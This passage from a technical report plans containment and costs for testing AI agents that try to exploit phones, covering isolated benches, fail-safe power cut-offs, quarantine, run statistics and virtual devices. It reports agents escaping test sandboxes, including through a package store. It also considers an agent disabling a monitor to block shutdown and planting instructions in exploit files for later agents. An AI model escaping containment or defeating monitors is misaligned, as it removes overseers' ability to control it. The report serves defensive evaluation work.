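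The management system must be out of the agent's reach. LAVA's normal setup conflicts with this because its control computers collect jobs by connecting out to the central server, and an isolated bench should block connections in that direction. Testers can give each bench a small relay machine between the control computer and the server that holds only one job and no server credentials. STF needs more rebuilding because its processes trust each other and it is designed to give users direct control of phones. It would be safer to let only staff use it, on phones that have already passed a reset.

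Quarantine rules should be stricter than LAVA's, which rely on a single failed check. A device should leave service if it fails verification, restarts without explanation, contacts a blocked destination or presents a new identity over USB. It should also leave after any run in which the agent gained deep control, even if the reset seems to have worked. A loose cable alone shouldn't put a device in quarantine, so operators need the log of USB identities to distinguish a bad connection from a changed identity.

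A quarantined phone should stay in a closed shielded box with its data connections unplugged. Testers who want to know what the agent left behind should copy what they can before reflashing the phone, since reflashing destroys the evidence. The person who returns the phone to service should not be someone who needs it to finish a set of runs.

LAVA's health value describes a device's condition now, but security testers also need its past. The record should be on a machine that no bench can write to, and should include:

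- every agent and task the device has hosted, and how each run ended
- every reset, with its duration and the results of the checks
- restarts, USB dropouts and blocked connections during runs
- repairs, battery inspections and changes of port or control computer
- every quarantine, with its reason and the name of the person who ended it

Operating records from device farms would also provide figures on failures and reset times, which nobody seems to publish. LAVA and STF already collect part of this information.

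The power cut-off should work even if the agent controls every computer on the bench. A separate controller, on its own network, should switch off the target device, the control computer and the bench's network equipment together. It should do this when the live monitor sends a signal or a person presses a button. It is safer if the controller also cuts the power when it loses contact with the monitor, because otherwise an agent could prevent a shutdown by disabling the monitor. The drawback is that a monitor crash will end a run even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

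Transcripts from a successful run may contain a complete exploit for phones that millions of people carry. Deleting them quickly would protect those people but could erase evidence of an escape that nobody had noticed yet. At Anthropic, an escape was found only in a later search. It is better to keep the transcripts encrypted in an archive away from the benches, limit access to a few named people, and log who opens what. No agent under test should be able to read the archive, because working exploits would help it far more than the leftovers AISI's agents found on GitHub.

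AWS destroys private phones when a customer's contract ends, and a security laboratory should do the same with any device it retires because the device can no longer be trusted. Staff should remove the battery first, because crushing or shredding it can start a fire, and then destroy the storage chip and any other chip that may hold the agent's code. They should keep a swollen battery in a fire-resistant container until a specialist collects it. Before the first run on a borrowed board, such as Arm's Morello, testers should agree with the lender on what will happen to the board if they can't restore it.

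## Cost calculations: real devices, virtual devices and parallel runs

The size of a rack depends on how many runs the testers need. One run of each challenge is rarely enough, because a model takes different steps each time, even when the phone and the prompt are identical.

### How many runs an evaluation needs

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran each of four older models 100 times against the same deliberately vulnerable server. The models fully succeeded in 85, 61, 56 and 25 runs. The weakest would fail three runs in a row about 42% of the time, so testers who stopped after three could easily conclude that it lacked the ability. Claude Sonnet 4, the model with 61 successes, succeeded in every run it was able to finish, and its other 39 runs ended early because Anthropic's service was overloaded.

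When an agent never succeeds, testers can still calculate how high its success rate might be. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The success rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 failed runs, and about 1% after 300.

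Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a cryptography challenge that a model solved in 1.7% of runs. At $3.81 per run, each success cost $224 on average. The table shows how easily a small evaluation would miss such an attack.

| Runs without a success | Success rate still possible | Chance of missing an attack that works in 1.7% of runs |
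|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 84% |
| 30 | 10% | 60% |
| 60 | 5% | 36% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.6% |

Some published intervals are slightly wider. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) gives upper limits of 20.4% for no successes in 15 runs and 6.0% for none in 60, using a two-sided interval that leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one.

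The rule holds only if the runs are independent. Anything left over from one run can help the agent in the next, and a single fault in the test bench can make a whole batch fail. The bound also applies only to the challenge, model and settings that the testers repeated. Thirty runs on thirty different challenges give some information about the average across the suite but very little about any one phone.

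Comparing two models takes more runs than most hardware laboratories could carry out. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that with 15 runs per model, they could reliably detect only differences of about 44 to 49 percentage points or more. By the same kind of calculation, distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 runs per model. Testers can save runs by pooling results across many challenges, but they learn only which model is better overall, not which phones it can break into.

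Irregular also recommends reporting how much testers spent on an unsolved challenge, since giving up after $2 means much less than giving up after $10,000. The 3/n rule gives a rough minimum for the average cost of a success. If n identical runs all failed, that cost is probably at least a third of the total spent, so $10,000 without a success suggests at least about $3,300.

### How many devices those runs need

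The number of devices is

N = R(t_run + t_reset) / (H × u),

where R is the number of runs, t_run and t_reset are the hours each run and reset take, H is the number of hours for which each device is available, and u is the share of that time in which it is usable. The numerator is the total device time that the work requires, and the denominator is the time that one device supplies.

Suppose a laboratory wants to complete 500 runs in 14 days (336 hours), and each run takes 20 hours plus a half-hour reset. The run length is an assumption within the range of 10 to 34 hours of active work in Anthropic's incidents. The reset time is also an assumption, as is the figure of 85% for the time each device is usable, because nobody publishes measured values. The runs need 500 × 20.5 = 10,250 device-hours, and each device supplies 336 × 0.85 = 285.6 hours. The laboratory therefore needs 36 devices (10,250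 / 285.6 = 35.9, rounded up), not counting spares.

Even 36 may be too few, because the formula allows a run to be split between two phones. A phone with 285.6 usable hours can complete only 13 runs of 20.5 hours. If every phone loses the same amount of time, the laboratory needs 39 phones. Four spares would bring the total to 43, but that number is also a guess without published failure rates for device farms.

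Run length has the largest effect on the number of devices needed. By the formula, ten-hour runs would need 19 devices and 34-hour runs would need 61. A slower reset matters much less when runs are this long. A reset of two hours instead of half an hour raises the number only from 36 to 39, so testers have little reason to skip checks after a long run.

When runs are short, resets take up most of a phone's time. A 10-minute run followed by a 30-minute reset occupies a phone for 40 minutes, so the laboratory needs four times as many phones as it would if resets took no time. For 10,000 such runs in the same two weeks, it would need 24 phones instead of 6.

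Staff hours can matter more than reset time. If someone has to press the buttons for each reset and works only on weekdays, a phone that finishes a run at five in the morning sits idle until the office opens. Each phone then completes one run per working day, or ten in two weeks. At 85% use, the laboratory would need 59 phones. Automating the button presses would eliminate the need for about 20 of these phones and their boxes and computers.

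Supply rather than money may limit how many CHERI boards a laboratory can get. Arm lends out its Morello boards in small numbers, so a laboratory might have only two. Under the same assumptions, two boards can complete 26 twenty-hour runs in two weeks. Even if all 26 failed, the true success rate could still be about 11%.

### Longer runs or more of them

The same device time can cover many short runs or fewer long ones. The 10,250 hours in the example would allow 4,100 two-hour runs with half-hour resets. If all of them failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be very low, but it would apply only to an agent that has to stop after two hours.

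Stopping a run early can hide what a strong model can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. On AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

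The best time limit depends on the model. In the software tests in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new cases after two hours, and its total had not clearly levelled off at six. A laboratory could run a few long trials first, find where progress stops, and set the limit for the remaining runs a little beyond that point.

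AISI suggests choosing the budget per run that gives the lowest cost per success. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones waste money on attempts that have already gone wrong. On a phone, every run also has a fixed cost for the reset and checks, however soon the agent stops, so the best budget allows longer runs than it would for software.

Successful runs usually end before the limit. In *ExploitGym*, Claude Mythos Preview took 55 minutes on average when it succeeded, compared with 102 minutes across all cases. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token. Until testers have pilot results, the limit is the safer value to use in the formula. After that, they should use the average run length.

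### A hardware budget

The table gives a budget for the two-week example with 39 benches. All prices and staff hours are planning assumptions, not suppliers' quotes.

| Item | Assumed price | Quantity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with memory tagging | $900 | 43 | $38,700 |
| Shielded box with filtered connections | $2,500 | 39 | $97,500 |
| Control computer | $300 | 39 | $11,700 |
| Power switch, cables and network parts for one bench | $300 | 39 | $11,700 |
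| Shared restore computers, firewall and monitoring | $10,000 | 1 set | $10,000 |
| Staff | $100 an hour | 661 hours | $66,100 |
| Total | | | $235,700 |

Staff time consists of 200 hours to set up the rack, 336 hours to keep one person on watch day and night, and 15 minutes per run for checks. On these assumptions, each run costs about $471, excluding model charges.

The phones account for only about a sixth of the total, so buying cheaper ones would save little, and cheaper phones often lack memory tagging. The boxes cost more than twice as much as the phones. If a suitable box cost $5,000 instead of $2,500, the total would rise by $97,500. A laboratory should therefore get a firm quote that includes the box's measured attenuation before pricing anything else.

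Most of the equipment can be reused. If the laboratory used the same rack for six evaluations of this size, each run would cost about $155, with about $63 for hardware and setup and $92 for the remaining staff time. This assumes that no agent ruins many phones and that the laboratory doesn't need new models for each evaluation. The second assumption is doubtful, because it may be impossible to restore a phone's older software after an update.

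CHERI boards are hard to include in such a budget, because a borrowed Morello board has no purchase price and the laboratory may be unable to replace it.

### What the model costs

Published software tests give a range of model costs per run:

- Wang and colleagues report averages from $3.40 for Claude Opus 4.7, which often gave up early, to $34.55 for GPT-5.5, with a two-hour limit.
- AISI paid about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, with a limit of 50 million tokens.
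- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that the best Opus 4.6 run at 100 million tokens took around ten hours. At that rate, a 20-hour run might use 200 million tokens. This estimate is probably high, because an agent that has to wait for a phone to restart would use fewer.

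Newer models have different prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads (repeated input that the service has already stored). OpenAI's price list gives the corresponding prices as $10, $50 and $1 for GPT-6 Astra, and $2, $10 and $0.20 for GPT-6 Sol. The estimates below assume 190 million tokens of cache reads, 8 million of new input and 2 million of output, and exclude any charge for writing to the cache.

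| Model | One 20-hour run | 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $182 | $91,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $370 | $185,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $74 | $37,000 |

The cost depends heavily on the share of input that is cached. Without caching, the Fable 5.2 run would cost about $1,660. OpenAI also charges more for long contexts, which would raise the GPT-6 Astra figure to $690.

For a first evaluation, the rack and its staff cost more than running any of these models. Once the laboratory has spread the cost of the hardware over several evaluations, running the strongest models costs more than the rack. Ending hopeless runs early then saves more than buying fewer phones.

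Testers should report model and bench costs separately, because an attacker does not pay for containment. If an agent breaks into a phone in 2% of runs and the model costs $182 per run, an attacker would spend about $9,100 on the model per success. The laboratory would spend a further $23,550 on its benches at the first-evaluation price, mostly for boxes, watchers and resets that an attacker would do without. An attacker can also reuse a working exploit on other phones of the same model, which spreads the cost over many victims.

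### What virtual devices offer

A laboratory can replace most of the hardware with virtual devices. Some run a phone's software directly on a server's processor. Others are emulators, which imitate a different processor instruction by instruction and are usually slower.

| Virtual device | Price | Reset | Parallel copies | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Cuttlefish | Free | New copy or saved state | Limited by the server | Phone makers' own software, modem firmware, real radios |
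| Corellium | Commercial licence | Saved state | Limited by the licence | Mobile modem, physical behaviour of the chip |
| QEMU | Free | Saved state | Limited by the server | Accurate timing, most phone-specific chips |
| Arm's Fixed Virtual Platforms | Some free, some licensed | Restart from a clean image | Limited by the server or licence | Accurate timing, side channels |
| CHERI emulators | Free | Saved state or clean image | Limited by the server | Timing, side channels, faults in the real chip |

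Cuttlefish is Google's virtual Android phone, built from Android's open-source code. Corellium offers both virtual Android phones and virtual iPhones, and the latter matter because Apple provides no full virtual iPhone for outside testers. QEMU is a general-purpose emulator, and Arm's platforms simulate its processor designs, sometimes before a chip exists.

Virtual devices need a server even when their software is free. If a virtual device's share of a server costs $0.20 an hour, which is also an assumption, the server cost for a 20-hour run is $4, and the model would account for nearly all of the total. Resetting a virtual device takes seconds or minutes and doesn't require anyone to press a button.

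Virtual devices can reproduce some hardware defences. QEMU can emulate memory tagging, and a CHERI emulator enforces CHERI's rules about pointers. An agent that breaks those rules on a correct emulator has found an important flaw, probably in the design or in the software that uses it. However, an attack may succeed because of a bug in the emulator. The emulator may also lack the real chip's flaws, particularly side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing.

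Saved states can also make an attack too easy. A phone randomly generates some secrets, including memory addresses and tags, when it or its apps start. If testers save a virtual phone after this happens, every restored copy has the same secrets. An agent that can request a reset could learn a secret in one attempt and use it in the next, whereas restarting a real phone would change it. The runs would also no longer be independent, so the 3/n rule would not apply. Testers can prevent this by restarting the virtual phone after each restore and checking that the random values have changed.

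### How closely virtual boards match real ones

*EMBEDGYM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of virtual and real boards. Its system imitates four microcontrollers, small chips that run a single program, along with 41 sensors, displays and other parts. It runs the same compiled file that a developer would install on the real board. In the 598 tasks, an agent has to write working firmware, not attack anything.

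To check the simulation, the team chose one firmware that passed and one that failed for each of 30 tasks, and installed all 60 on real boards. The results matched in 59 cases (98.3%). With a sample of 60, the true rate could be as low as about 91%.

The one mismatch came from an electronic compass. The agent's firmware read only two of the sensor's three axes. According to its datasheet, the sensor should not update until the program has read all three, so in the simulation the reading froze and the firmware failed. The real board had a compatible copy of the sensor that didn't enforce this rule, so the same firmware appeared to work.

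This matters more for security tests than a 1.7% error rate suggests. The hardware deviated from its documentation, which the simulation followed, and attackers look for such differences between documented and actual behaviour. Firmware written for ordinary tasks mostly stays within documented behaviour, so the high agreement between simulation and hardware is weak evidence that the simulation would reproduce exploits, which deliberately go outside that behaviour.

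*EMBEDGYM* also starts its test clock when the application begins and clears the earlier start-up messages. This is sensible for comparing boards, because start-up takes four millionths of a second on one and about half a second on another. In a persistence test, though, the agent may have changed the start-up process, so testers would have to record start-up as well.

The system shows why virtual devices are useful for search. The agents produced working firmware in 79.9% of runs when they could only compile it. Letting them read its printed output raised this to only 80.8%, but letting them change inputs and inspect parts of the virtual board raised it to 89.1%. An attacking agent would probably benefit from similar access. With that access, the virtual result would measure what the agent can find with unusually good tools, because a locked phone offers far less to inspect.

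Zhao and colleagues graded 14,352 runs, a number that would also have been difficult to reach on hardware. If each run had needed a half-hour reset on a real board, the resets alone would have taken 7,176 device-hours. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate model, cost about three cents per task with full access.

García-Carrasco and colleagues ran firmware for the ESP32, a common microcontroller, in QEMU. Seven models attempted five control tasks, such as keeping a tank between two levels, in a total of 420 runs. The best, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 14 of 15 runs under the study's main conditions. The firmware exchanged text messages with a simulated machine instead of reading sensors and switching pumps. Identical inputs always gave identical results, so differences between repeated runs came from the agent. On a real board, testers would have to separate variation caused by the agent from variation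 caused by the board.

The study contains no comparison with real boards, so it is evidence that such tests are repeatable, but not that they are accurate. García-Carrasco and colleagues say that only real hardware can fully reveal effects such as sensor jitter, communication delays, start-up disturbances and the behaviour of watchdogs (timers that restart a stuck device). A watchdog could easily make an exploit fail by restarting the board before the exploit finishes.

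### What 898 containers can and cannot test

*ExploitGym*, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were running when they broke out in July, has 898 cases based on real vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. Each target runs in a container, and each connection to a kernel target gets its own virtual machine. The agent can ask a controller to restore the target.

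Wang and colleagues gave each agent four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. One of their 96-core servers could run up to 24 agents at once if the targets needed no cores. At two hours per case, it would finish the benchmark in about 75 hours.

Phones couldn't do the same, mainly because the cases require many different vulnerable versions of software. A container can hold any old version, but a phone with rollback protection may not start one. Device time is a smaller obstacle, since eight phones could complete 898 two-hour runs in two weeks, even with half-hour resets. Two-hour runs also suit a task where the flaw is already known, and finding an unknown one in a phone may take much longer.

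A laboratory that switches off a defence to simplify its virtual phone could overstate an agent's success several times over. In the benchmark's main test, which ran with standard defences off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 120. When the researchers repeated those cases with the defences on, the numbers fell to 45 and 21. The test didn't cover Android or iOS, so it doesn't show how much further memory tagging on a phone would reduce the numbers.

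Agents also exploited flaws other than the ones the researchers intended. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of the 226 cases in which it captured the flag. On a virtual phone, such a flaw could be in the virtual device itself, in which case exploiting it would not show that the real phone is vulnerable.

### Searching on virtual devices and confirming on hardware

In a staged evaluation, agents use many virtual devices to search for attacks. Testers then try the promising ones on real phones, fully resetting the phones between attempts.

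Suppose that 500 virtual runs produce 50 possible attacks, and an agent gets three five-hour sessions on a real phone to adapt each attack to the hardware. With a half-hour reset per session, this takes 825 device-hours, so testers would need three phones instead of 39 to finish in two weeks. The number of attacks and the session length are assumptions, but the reduction would still be large if both doubled.

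Confirming attacks on real hardware removes those that work only because the virtual device is too simple, but it can't recover attacks that the virtual stage missed. The compass firmware in *EMBEDGYM* failed in simulation and worked on the board, so a staged test would have discarded it. Attacks through a radio, a side channel or a manufacturer's own apps may never appear in the virtual stage. This gap is serious because GPT-5.6 Sol's phone finding may well have been an attack through the manufacturer's apps.

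Testers can estimate how much they are missing by running some agents on real phones without first requiring a success on a virtual device. Sixty such runs of 20 hours would need five more phones, for a total of eight. If none of the 60 succeeded, the success rate for attacks that work only on hardware could still be as high as about 5%. With no successes in 500 direct runs, that upper limit would be 0.6%. The staged design therefore gives a weaker result for these attacks, and the report should list the number of direct runs next to the number of virtual ones.

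Testers should also repeat some failed virtual runs on hardware, such as those that Irregular would credit with partial progress. Adding a few other failures chosen at random would show whether this selection rule misses runs worth repeating.

With eight benches, nine phones and the same shared equipment, the hardware cost in the earlier budget falls from about $170,000 to $43,000. Model costs hardly change, because the agents still do most of their searching. Staff costs may not fall much either, since someone still has to watch the virtual runs.

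Virtual devices also bring back a containment risk that separate control computers were supposed to reduce, because many targets and agents share one server. Trail of Bits found that a cyber-capable agent may escape from a virtual machine. An escaped agent could reach other runs, copy their exploits or alter their results. A virtual phone doesn't need a shielded box because it has no radio, but the agent can also attack the virtual device's own software.

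The network rules in *ExploitGym* help with only part of this. They let agents reach only an internal network and an allowlist of sites for packages and build tools. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package store, so strong agents need an offline copy of the packages and tools in place of even this limited access.

The safest arrangement gives each agent its own cheap server, which holds no secrets and which testers erase after the run. This loses some of the saving from sharing, but if a whole server cost $2 an hour, a 20-hour run would cost $40, far less than a run on a new rack. A hosted service such as Corellium would keep the agent away from the laboratory's own machines, but the provider would then hold any exploit the agent found and bear some of the risk of an escape. Testers would need the provider's permission for that.

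The transfer between the two stages needs its own controls because an exploit is a file that an agent wrote, and it could contain instructions for the next agent or an attack on the control computer. Testers should move the file in one direction only, record what they moved, and deliver it to the phone through the same restricted commands as any other agent input. The machine that carries the file should never connect to the store of firmware images.
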